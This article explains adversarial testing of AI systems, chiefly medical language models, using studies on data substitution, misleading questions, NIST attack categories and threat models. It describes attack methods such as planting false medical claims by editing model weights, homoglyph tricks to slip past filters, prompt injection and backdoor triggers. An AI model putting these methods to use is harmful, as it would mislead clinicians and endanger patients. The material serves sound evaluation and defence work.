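# Adversarial provocation testing of AI systems

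## What provocation testing is

A provocation test is an attempt to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system behave incorrectly, in order to learn how easily that happens. The tester may change the data the system relies on, send it questions built to mislead it, or tamper with the model or its training. "Provocation test" is not a standard term. Most of the literature uses the terms "adversarial testing", "robustness testing" or "red teaming".

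Medical software offers an example of each approach, and the first is based on data. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 language models (programs that read and write text) the records of real hospital patients and asked which medications to prescribe. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the blood thinner enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for one patient, even though the record it was given stated a heparin allergy. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the input eliminated 85.4% of such errors.

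That study used unaltered records, so it was an ordinary test that happened to catch a failure. A provocation tester would change the allergy entry on purpose. Enoxaparin should be off the list when the allergy is recorded, but may return when only that entry is deleted. If both versions produce the same prescription, the entry is probably having no effect. This method is data substitution, and the unaltered record is its base case. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this sort on 28 models, with changes to details such as age, pregnancy and kidney function. Average accuracy was 63.6% on questions with a fixed patient and 45.1% on questions where a detail had changed. The two sets contain different questions, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty. On 89 matched pairs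 of cases, which give a cleaner measure, the models got both cases right in only 20.0% of pairs on average.

An adversarial query is an input that someone writes or generates to cause a specified failure. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) built a program to create misleading questions. It took examination questions that a model had answered correctly and rewrote them until the model answered incorrectly. The program could use six techniques, including wrapping the question in a distracting story, adding more wrong options, planting a cue that favours a wrong answer, and inserting a physiologically impossible detail.

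The tampered model file comes from *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted a false medical claim in a model by changing about 1.1% of the numbers that make it up, and repeated this for 1,025 false statements. One altered model asserted in several different contexts that nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, treats high blood sugar. The models' general ability to predict text did not suffer, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the change. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the attack needs only write access to the file, which anyone who downloads an open model has. A tester can plant such a claim to find out whether a hospital's acceptance checks would catch it.

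### The system and the tester's access to it

Training automatically adjusts a very large set of numbers in a model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit its training examples. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, while the input changes from one use to the next. A language model's input is called the prompt, and it usually includes more than the user's question. Developers put their own instructions before the question, and the software may add documents it has looked up, such as a patient's record. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many security weaknesses to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker can pass off one as the other.

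An agent is a program that acts as well as answers. It works towards a goal that someone has set, uses tools such as a web browser or a database, reads the results and chooses its next step. Someone still has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent with the wrong permissions may already have acted on its own mistake, for example by changing a patient's medication list.

Safeguards are the measures that prevent bad outputs or limit the damage they do. Developers build some into the model, by training it to refuse certain requests, and put others around it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends four layers for hospitals: control over who can use the system, screening of inputs, checks on outputs, and human approval of high-impact actions such as edits to clinical records. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation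 of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) counts filters as part of the AI system. A tester has good reason to do the same, because a model that fails on its own may be tolerable behind a filter, and a fairly harmless model can become dangerous once it is connected to a prescribing tool. The target system is therefore the exact combination of model, settings, instructions, filters and connected tools under test.

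White-box testing uses access to the model's internals. A tester who has the weights can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards the failure, while an outsider has to rely on trial and error. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs, as a customer would. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the whole system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about it. They treat white-box attacks as a way to examine the worst case and black-box attacks as the most practical. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights. A test's threat model specifies which of these it assumes, as part of describing the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

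Attack inputs calculated on an open model sometimes also work on a closed one, even though nobody outside the company can inspect it. Keeping the weights secret therefore does not limit attackers to guessing.

### How it differs from other tests

An ordinary accuracy test samples the inputs a system will typically receive and counts how many it handles correctly. In an adversarial test, according to Google's developer guide *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, the tester selects inputs that are likely to produce a bad output, including unusual ones. The guide's definition covers both malicious and inadvertently harmful input, so a tester who is trying to make the system fail may be imitating a user who means no harm.

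The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. Pan and colleagues used MedQA, a set of questions modeled on the US medical licensing examination. The median score of their 16 models was 86%, and it was still 80% when the instructions said that more than one option could be correct. They then sampled 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and had the attacking program attack them for up to five rounds. It turned 94% of the correct answers into wrong ones. The most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, still failed on 69%.

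The 94% is an attack success rate, the share of attack goals reached, not an error rate. The program had several tries at each goal and chose each next move based on the model's last answer. The figure therefore measures how easily a persistent opponent could find a failure in the models of 2025. A doctor who asks a plain question once should see errors much less often. Pan and colleagues suggest that the high examination scores may reflect superficial memorization. That may be right, but a model that had reasoned its way to the right answer might also abandon it after five rounds of misdirection, and this experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

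A natural-robustness test also departs from clean, typical inputs, but its noise or changed conditions are not chosen to do harm. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* describes a test in which researchers added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike ("decease" for "disease") and left words out, as hurried patients do. Such a test becomes a provocation test once the tester starts searching for misspellings that fool the model. Goh and colleagues give an example of a provocation, in which an attacker replaces some letters of a forbidden question with Cyrillic letters that look the same, so that a safeguard may fail to recognise it.

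Data substitution can change the correct answer, unlike a typing error or a misleading cue, where a model fails if its answer changes. If a tester changes a patient's kidney function, for example, the model may fail by repeating its original answer. Hou and colleagues found that models did worse when the change removed a danger. Accuracy averaged 57.7% on questions where the patient's details made a drug warning apply and 37.1% where they lifted it. In most of the wrong answers to questions where the warning no longer applied, the model mentioned the changed detail but still kept the warning.

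### Names and origins

Adversarial testing is the closest synonym for provocation testing. Robustness testing is a wider term, since it also covers noise. Red teaming is the loosest of the three. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods, which is close to provocation testing. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want a much broader meaning, a critical-thinking exercise that begins before anyone has built the system and includes asking whether the problem needs AI at all. They complain that current practice has narrowed to finding flaws in models, and that the field lacks agreement on scope, structure and criteria. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) also differed in emphasis. Those at outside testing firms described simulated attacks to find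 technical risks, while several others stressed catching harmful content before it appears. On the broad view, provocation testing is one component of red teaming. That seems right, because making a finished system fail cannot determine whether anyone should have built it.

"Red team" comes from the military. In Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, red pieces stood for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams that assessed the security of classified systems, as Majumdar and colleagues recount. Machine learning researchers came to the idea through spam filtering, which Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled in 2004 as a game in which the spammer rewrites messages to get past the filter. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too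 slight for a person to see could make an image-recognition network mislabel a photograph. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test questions for another. ChatGPT appeared that November, and less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

### The NIST taxonomy

The March 2025 edition of the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues defines common terms for attacks. It first divides AI systems into predictive ones, which sort or score things (a spam filter, a tumour detector), and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content.

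Against predictive systems it lists three broad classes of attack:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input at the time of use so that the model misjudges it, often in a way that people do not notice.
- Poisoning: the attacker interferes with training, either through the training data or through the model's weights.
- Privacy attacks: the attacker extracts information, for example whether a certain person's record was in the training data.

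Attacks on generative systems are grouped by their route. Supply-chain attacks poison the data or ready-made models that developers take from others. In a direct prompting attack, the user is the attacker. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that gets past restrictions on what the model may produce. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the system later reads, and the user is often the victim. In the narrow sense, "prompt injection" means only the indirect form, but Vassilev and colleagues also use it for users' attempts to override a developer's instructions.

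The taxonomy sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls, and this criterion best matches the three approaches to provocation. Sorting by the visible failure would not work, because the same bad advice can come from a doctored prompt or doctored training. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4, now an old model, had an accuracy below 1% when asked to tell clean responses from malicious ones.

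| Provocation | What the tester controls | Class for predictive systems | Class for generative systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data substitution | Input data, or documents the system reads | Evasion, loosely | Indirect prompt injection, if the new material contains instructions |
| Adversarial query | The queries sent to the system | Evasion | Direct prompting |
| Attack on the model or its training | Training data, weights or source code | Poisoning | Supply chain (data and model poisoning) |

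Data substitution fits the taxonomy worst. In an evasion attack, the altered input still resembles the original and the attacker wants a different output from it, whereas a tester who deletes an allergy from a patient's record has changed which output is correct. A swapped fact that contains no instructions is not prompt injection either. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude inaccuracy outside adversarial use, so a prescribing model that overlooks allergies falls outside their scope until somebody exploits the weakness. A tester should still include the case, because the patient is at risk either way.

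Backdoors fall into more than one category in the table. The attacker plants a behaviour during training and later activates it with a chosen trigger in the input, so a full test has to control both the training and the input.

The table omits privacy attacks because they extract information and do not cause wrong behaviour. It also omits some malicious downloads, even ones labelled as AI models. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), that a repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, imitated an OpenAI release and had over 200,000 downloads. The repository contained a program that fetched information-stealing software onto Windows computers. This malware targeted the computer, so questioning the model would not have exposed it. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to conventional cybersecurity.

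## Defining the failure, the system and the attacker

Two careful teams can test the same chatbot and report very different failure rates. Perhaps one team counted every wrong answer and the other only the harmful ones, or one tried each attack once and the other a hundred times. Testers avoid this by defining four things in writing before testing: the failure, the target system, the range of cases the result should apply to, and the attacker. Testers who make these choices after seeing the results can usually find a definition that gives the number they wanted.

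A conventional threat model describes the attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider, three-part model for jailbreaks. It also suits most provocation tests.

- The success criterion, *s*, is a rule that takes a response and the request behind it and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. It judges the response against the original request, not the disguised version that the attacker sent.
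- The goal distribution, *D*, covers the requests that attackers might want fulfilled and how often each would come up.
- The conditions, *C*, are the constraints, resources and information under which the attack takes place.

For a given target system, these three parts define a single quantity, the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from the distribution:

α = Pr[*s*(*R*; *P*) = 1], with *P* drawn from *D*

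Here *P* is the original request and *R* is the system's response after the attacker has done whatever *C* allows. Testers cannot observe α directly. They use a finite list of test items in place of *D* and a judge in place of *s*, so their attack success rate is only an estimate of α. A badly chosen list or an error-prone judge will make that estimate inaccurate.

An accurate estimate can still be useless if the definition behind it is poor. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". People would apply that rule consistently, but it would measure nothing about safety.

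A tester who only wants to know whether a failure is possible needs one clear example of it, and does not have to say how often such requests come up. Reporting the result as a percentage or comparing it with another result requires the full threat model.

### Writing the failure criterion

A usable failure criterion specifies which feature of a response makes it a failure and what source determines the right answer. It also states in advance how to classify awkward cases, such as refusals, hedged answers and answers that contradict themselves. "The assistant gives dangerous advice" is too vague, because two people reading the same response could easily disagree about whether it fits.

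A failure rate can depend heavily on how failure is defined, as shown by a test of how chatbots answered American voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers to October's questions on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, while 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Both figures are legitimate, but an election official would probably care more about the lower one, while a developer looking for stale information would want the higher one.

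Testers can find out whether two people would apply a criterion alike by having them label the same few dozen responses separately. The two then compare their labels, rewrite the rule wherever they disagreed, and repeat the exercise on new responses. Google warns that raters may label the same content differently because of their background, knowledge or beliefs, and recommends giving them written guidelines or templates. It also advises against test items to which several labels could apply, such as both hate speech and obscenity. Some disagreements will remain however often the rule is rewritten, because people differ over what counts as a stereotype or as hateful. The tester then has to choose a definition, state it and accept that others will dispute it.

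When the criterion comes from a company's usage policy or a legal duty, the tester should record the version and date. OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times, and Chouldechova and colleagues had to consult an old version to determine whether a published set of test questions matched it.

### Checking the test items

That set came from Junjie Chu and colleagues, who had written 160 "harmful" prompts to compare jailbreak methods, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large AI companies. They reported that jailbreaks in the "political activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited such activities.

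Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the policy that was probably in force at the time. That policy banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that complying with one prompt would clearly break the policy, that seven prompts were borderline, and that complying with the other two would not break it on any reasonable reading.

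Most of the problems come from how the prompts are phrased. Many of them, such as a request for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, open with "Can you". A model that replies "yes, what is your campaign about?" has confirmed an ability but not yet produced any campaign material. Another prompt asks for campaign materials for various demographic groups but leaves out the word "political", and Meta's Llama 3 answered it as a marketing question. The one clearly violating prompt asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it.

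The seven borderline verdicts point to flaws in the policy as well as in the prompts. The policy forbade users to "perform or facilitate" the banned activities, and it is hard to say whether a few generic steps for building a campaign chatbot count as facilitating one. A tester who reuses a policy's wording needs to add rules for cases it leaves unclear. The models in that study are old now, but the audit examined the questions, which would be just as unsuitable for testing a new model.

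Testers can easily catch bad items by sending them unaltered before attacking anything. Without any jailbreak, Chu and colleagues' prompts "succeeded" 31% of the time on the most resistant model and 52% on the least. In some categories, including adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%. Either those models were extremely unsafe or the prompts were harmless. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which suggests the latter. A high success rate without an attack is a reason to reread the items.

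Good test items can also stop being useful. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a published test set, a better score on that set no longer shows that the model has improved.

### The range of cases

Even when every item is sound, the result applies only to cases like those in the list. The voting test handled this fairly well, because its researchers sent common searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word, so the questions resemble what voters type. But the test covered 63 closely fought races, and voters in safe districts may get better or worse answers.

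Results can also depend on the language of the test. The platforms gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English, a gap that an English-only test would have missed. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester working in two languages needs the same definition of the failure in both, but may need different procedures to detect it.

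Comparisons between topics need the same caution. A report might state that a model is more vulnerable on adult content than on crime when the only difference is that the adult-content prompts were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. The comparison is meaningful if both sets of prompts reflect what users of the deployed system ask, because the two rates then describe what happens in use.

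### Testing the system that people use

The voting test also led to a dispute about which system it had tested. Gardner reports that Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, the worst rate among the seven platforms. According to NPR's "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters" (November 2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit behind the test, replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

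Anthropic raised a reasonable objection. Programmers use a developer interface to connect a model to their own software, and it may lack the instructions, filters and tools, such as web search, that the company adds to its consumer product. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic explains that Claude does not automatically know about events after its training data ends, but can find current information when search is switched on. Voting deadlines and rules change, so a version without search should give more outdated answers, and it would be unfair to judge a product that normally has search by those answers.

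The testers also responded to the objection in the right way, by repeating the test where the public uses the system. How well this answers the objection depends on how many questions they repeated and how close the two error rates were.

In early 2024, about 50 experts tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. Writing in the Las Vegas Sun, the organisers acknowledged that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. They defended the choice by arguing that chatbots and other services are built on these interfaces. That is a good reason to treat the results as evidence about the underlying models, but the results do not show what a voter would have seen on a particular website.

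A tester who needs the developer interface for speed can send most of the questions through it and a random sample through the public product as well. If the two error rates differ, the public one should take precedence. Sometimes the developer interface is the right target, for instance when a hospital builds its own software on it. In either case, the tester records whatever could change the answer: the model version, the date, the hidden instructions, the tools, the type of account, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

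### The attacker's access, knowledge and budget

Access means what the attacker can change. A member of the public can usually type questions and perhaps upload a file, while an employee of the model's supplier may be able to replace the model. Knowledge is separate from access, since an outsider may have read leaked copies of the hidden instructions, and a user with full access to the question box may not know which model is behind it. The conditions should also specify whether the attacker can practise on the target system or has to prepare on a different model and hope that the attack works on the target.

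Testers most easily forget to define the attacker's budget. It includes money, computing time and skill, but the number of attempts and whether the attacker sees the result of each one often matter most. If Pan and colleagues' attacking program had been given a single blind attempt instead of five rounds, it would have done worse, and the same models would have looked safer.

The budget should match what a plausible attacker would have. Allowing a thousand attempts makes sense for a public chatbot that anyone can script, but less sense for a forged referral letter, since a hospital would notice long before the thousandth. If the tester is unsure, it is better to allow too many attempts than too few, because attackers' tools tend to get cheaper and a generous budget keeps the result useful for longer.

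### Three planning guides

Several organisations publish procedures for adversarial testing, and they put the planning effort in different places.

In Google's approach, a team first needs a safety policy that lists what the product must not do, and it tests for violations of each point. The team then lists common and rare uses of the product, and collects queries that vary in length, vocabulary, phrasing and topic. If existing test sets leave gaps, it writes a few dozen examples per category by hand and expands them with software.

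This gives good coverage but does not supply a goal distribution. A set with equal numbers of queries on 40 topics will find more kinds of failure than a set on one topic, but its overall failure rate will not describe any real group of users. Google's procedure also has no step for describing the attacker, and it leaves the guidelines for raters until the system has produced its outputs, so the raters may fit the rule to answers they have already seen.

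The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has 15 steps, and the first seven come before any attack. The organisation first decides to launch a red team, finds the budget and hires outsiders if necessary. It then studies how the system is built and used, sets the scope and schedule, prepares a test environment and confirms whom the testers should alert if something goes wrong. The testers don't develop risk scenarios until the sixth step, when they draw on the system's configuration, the information worth protecting and a list of safety concerns that includes fairness and privacy. In the seventh step, they turn these into attack scenarios and choose where to enter the system.

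The Japanese procedure is much more specific about access than Google's definition. It is also narrower, because it takes the viewpoint of people who intend to abuse or destroy an AI system. Google's definition also covers users who cause harm by accident, who are likely to outnumber deliberate attackers in a hospital.

The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft released for public comment in July. In the planning phase, the team defines its objectives, brings together people with the right skills and agrees on rules of engagement (what the testers may and may not do).

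In the OWASP procedure, much of what the Japan AI Safety Institute counts as planning happens after the testers have started probing the system. During reconnaissance, they might identify the model's family from how it refuses unsafe requests. They then map every point where someone could reach or influence the system, and this map becomes the test plan. An outside tester who gets no help from the owner has to work this way. A hospital testing its own software can look up most of this information, and is better off doing so because a wrong guess about the target would undermine the rest of the test.

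Testers who follow these procedures still need to write down a threat model. *AI security testing*, from the separate OWASP AI Exchange project, comes closest to an explicit instruction to do so, since one of its early steps is identifying the "threat actors".

### A worked example: the hospital assistant

An imaginary hospital wants to test an assistant for its doctors. A doctor enters a prescription and asks whether it is safe for the patient. The software fetches the patient's record, including allergies, current medicines, laboratory results and scanned letters, along with passages from the hospital's drug guide. It passes all of this to a language model, which replies in a few sentences. The hospital downloaded the model's weights, trained the model further on old pharmacy decisions and runs it on its own servers. The assistant cannot issue a prescription or edit a record.

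The target system is this whole assembly, with the model, settings, instructions and drug guide frozen on a stated date. Testers use the same screen as the doctors, on a copy of the system that is cut off from live patients.

The hospital has 200 base cases from last year's prescriptions for adult inpatients, 100 safe and 100 unsafe. Two pharmacists judged each case separately, and the hospital kept only cases on which they agreed. The results will therefore apply only to adult inpatients with fairly clear-cut prescriptions, and they may overstate the assistant's performance because cases on which the pharmacists disagreed are missing. Unsafe prescriptions are far more common in this set than on a real ward, so the hospital reports results for safe and unsafe prescriptions separately.

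The failure criterion reads as follows:

- **Missed danger:** the pharmacists agreed that the prescription is unsafe, and the reply states anywhere that the doctor can give the drug as prescribed. This includes replies that add a caution, and replies that attach a condition which the record already settles, such as "safe if kidney function is normal".
- **False alarm:** the pharmacists agreed that the prescription is safe, and the reply tells the doctor to withhold it, change it or ask a pharmacist first.
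- **No verdict:** the reply neither approves the prescription nor advises against it. Testers count these replies separately.

A reply that both approves a drug and warns against it fails under this rule, whichever half of the test set the case comes from. This is deliberate, because a doctor in a hurry may read only the approval or only the warning. A correct verdict with a wrong reason does not count as a failure, but testers record it. False alarms have to count as failures because an assistant that objected to every prescription would never miss a danger, but doctors would soon stop reading its replies.

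When testers change a fact about the patient, the pharmacists agree on the right answer for the new version before anyone runs it. The right answer stays the same if testers only add a forged letter or a hidden instruction, because the patient hasn't changed.

This criterion is the first part of the threat model. For the goals, each base case supplies one attack goal, which is to get the wrong verdict on that case. The conditions depend on who or what is causing the trouble:

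| Source of trouble | Aim | Knowledge | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the record | None | None | One fact in the record | One change at a time |
| Patient who wants a drug the hospital would refuse | Missed danger | That the hospital uses an assistant | Letters, photographs and recordings sent to the hospital | Three items per case, without seeing the replies |
| Doctor who wants an order approved | Missed danger | The assistant's replies, but not its hidden instructions | The question box | 20 messages per case |
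| Insider at the model's supplier | Missed danger whenever a chosen phrase appears in the record | Weights, instructions and training data | The model file and the training examples | Two weeks' work and one server |

An error in the record involves no attacker, but it can hurt the patient just as badly. It can also change the verdict in either direction, so its row uses all 200 cases, while the other three rows use only the 100 unsafe prescriptions.

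Each row gets its own result. Averaging them would require knowing the ratio of patients who forge letters to supplier employees who tamper with a model, which the hospital doesn't know.

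## Changing facts in the input

A substitution test compares the system's answer to a base case with its answer to a copy in which the tester has changed a fact. Before running the test, the tester has to decide how the two answers should compare, which depends on the kind of change.

| Swap | What the tester changes | Example for the hospital assistant | Correct reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A fact with no bearing on the answer | The patient's occupation | The same verdict |
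| Decisive | A fact that settles the answer | Kidney function, moved across the limit in the drug guide | The opposite verdict |
| Missing answer | The right answer, or a fact needed to reach it, disappears | The kidney result, now "not available" | A reply that the assistant cannot judge the prescription without the result |
| False fact | An entry becomes impossible | A body temperature of 48 °C | A reply that points out the error |

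A test needs both harmless and decisive swaps. An assistant that ignored the record would pass every harmless swap because its verdict would never change, and one that reversed its verdict after any edit would pass every decisive swap.

The hospital's failure criterion must be extended to cover the last two rows. It counts replies without a verdict separately, but a doctor needs a reply without a verdict when the kidney result is missing. For these swaps, a reply is right if it names the missing or impossible entry, and wrong if it gives a verdict without mentioning the problem.

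A planted falsehood also has to be detectable from the input. A body temperature of 48 °C is detectable because no living patient could have it, but a reader couldn't tell from the record that a weight of 82 kg should have been 62 kg. If the tester plants the plausible weight, the assistant should use it, and whether the error matters depends on the drug.

### Checking a relation instead of an answer

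When nobody knows the right answer to the base case, or experts disagree about it, a tester can still check how the two answers relate. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Opening the Software Engineering Toolbox for the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Ahuja, Belaid and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that ranks job applicants. A given CV has no precise correct position, but adding relevant keywords should move it up the ranking.

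The tester takes a system *f*, an input *x* and a change *T*, and checks whether *f*(*x*) and *f*(*T*(*x*)) stand in the required relation. Suppose *f* suggests a drug dose and *T* lowers the patient's kidney function. If the drug builds up when the kidneys work badly, the dose should not rise, so the required relation is *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≤ *f*(*x*). Two pharmacists may agree on this even if they disagree about the ideal dose.

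The relation has to be true of every case it covers, and specialists should check this. Some diuretics, for example, need higher doses when the kidneys work badly. A relation can also hold between two wrong answers, so software that suggests the same fatal dose twice passes the test.

Pan and colleagues tested models for bias this way. They had each model answer 415 multiple-choice questions about patients five times each and used the majority answer as the reference. Then they altered the question and recorded a bias whenever the majority answer changed. Labels such as "very low income patient" changed the answer in 24.0% of cases on average. Adding one sentence that invited a known error of judgement, such as deferring to a senior colleague, changed it in 81.1%.

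Not all of those changes are mistakes. One of the labels was "unhoused patient", and whether a patient has a home can properly affect the decision to discharge them, but it should not affect whether chest pain is urgent. A tester who uses such labels needs to keep only the questions where the label is irrelevant.

### Preparing the altered copy

Changing a fact in a record is hard because the same fact often appears in several places. A patient's kidney function may be in the laboratory results, in an estimate calculated from them and in a scanned letter. If the tester edits only one of these, the record contradicts itself, and the test measures whether the assistant notices contradictions rather than whether it changes its verdict when a decisive fact changes. The tester therefore finds and changes every copy of the fact and everything derived from it, and leaves the rest of the record unchanged.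 A pharmacist then reads the altered record and confirms the new verdict.

The tester should also save the full prompt that the software assembled. If the software never fetched the altered entry, the change could not have affected the assistant's verdict. That is still a failure of the target system, but retraining the model would not fix it. The same check applies to facts in documents that the system fetches while it works.

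Free text adds its own difficulties, and researchers learned many of them from school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. Changing the names doesn't affect the answer, while changing the numbers changes the answer but not the steps needed to reach it.

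The models did better with new names than with new numbers. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the centre of their scores on the new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They hypothesised that the models of the time were copying patterns from their training and could not truly reason.

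Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

A question with the numbers 44 and 58 has a γ of about 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 has a γ of about 5.4, so each extra digit adds one. The change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models after adjusting for γ, so some of the apparent failure to reason was probably trouble with longer sums.

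The other models may still be affected, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily miss statistical significance. The re-examination also covered only open models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Still, it shows that a decisive swap can accidentally make a question harder. In the hospital example, moving a kidney result from far above the limit to just below it changes the verdict, but it also turns an easy case into a close one. The tester can avoid this by placing the new value about as far from the limit as the old one.

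Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sounded relevant but did not change the correct answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Clauses like this reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

An added clause also makes the question longer and puts another number into it, and either could cause errors on its own. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) controls for this by pairing every distracting clause with a filler clause of matching length that uses the same number in a purely descriptive way. If accuracy is lower with the distracting clause than with the filler, the cause is what the clause seems to mean. In the paper's tests, padding the problems changed accuracy by only 0.4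 percentage points when models answered directly and 1.6 points when they wrote out their reasoning. A hospital tester who adds a sentence about a patient's herbal tea can likewise make a control copy with an equally long sentence about visiting hours.

### Harmless changes and current models

The 2024 arithmetic results are a poor guide to 2026 models. For *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of much harder problems, from a mathematics competition for strong school students, without changing any facts. They reversed the word order, interleaved two problems or wrote the text around the edge of a rectangle, and told the model how to undo the change. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while some open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

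Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled problems. Testers should count refusals separately, because a refusal leaves the problem unsolved but does not show that the scrambling confused the model.

Smaller disturbances can also reduce performance. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered the scores of the version of GPT-5.4 that reasons before answering by an average of 14.7 percentage points, with school arithmetic again the most vulnerable task. This seems odd because the same model coped well with text written around a rectangle. One possible explanation is that Golikov and colleagues explained each transformation to the model, whereas typing errors come without an explanation.

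Current models also seem good at noticing some planted errors, at least in mathematics. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave models altered partial solutions. On some kinds of alteration, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed within about one percentage point of their normal accuracy of 98% or 99%. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, corrected the planted error and reached the right answer. However, an error in a sum contradicts the rest of the working, so it is easier to catch than a wrong entry in a patient's record, which may not contradict anything.

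### Taking away the right answer

A simple way to change a multiple-choice question is to remove the right answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the right treatment should choose the new option, because that treatment is no longer listed, but a model that has learned to associate certain symptoms with certain answers may pick the most familiar option left.

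A clinician checked every altered question, and 68 of the 100 went into the test. This check is essential because removing the best option sometimes leaves another that a doctor could defend, and the answer key would then mark a sensible choice as wrong.

Bedi and colleagues asked six models to reason step by step through both versions of the 68 questions. All six did worse on the altered ones:

| Model | Right on the originals | Right on the altered versions | Drop | Drop in percentage points |
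|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 | 38.2 |

These figures come from the article's table. The article's text assigns the drops of 18, 23 and 25 differently among Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but only the table's assignment fits the scores before and after.

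The two models designed to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. This fits the view that reasoning helps, though two models are weak evidence. Bedi and colleagues treat a drop as a sign that a model relies on patterns instead of reasoning, but a model that reasons could also score lower. It might work out the right treatment, fail to find it among the options and choose the nearest one, because examinations normally ask for the best answer available. It might also have learned that "none of the other answers" is seldom correct. No doctors took the altered test, so it is unclear how far their scores would fall.

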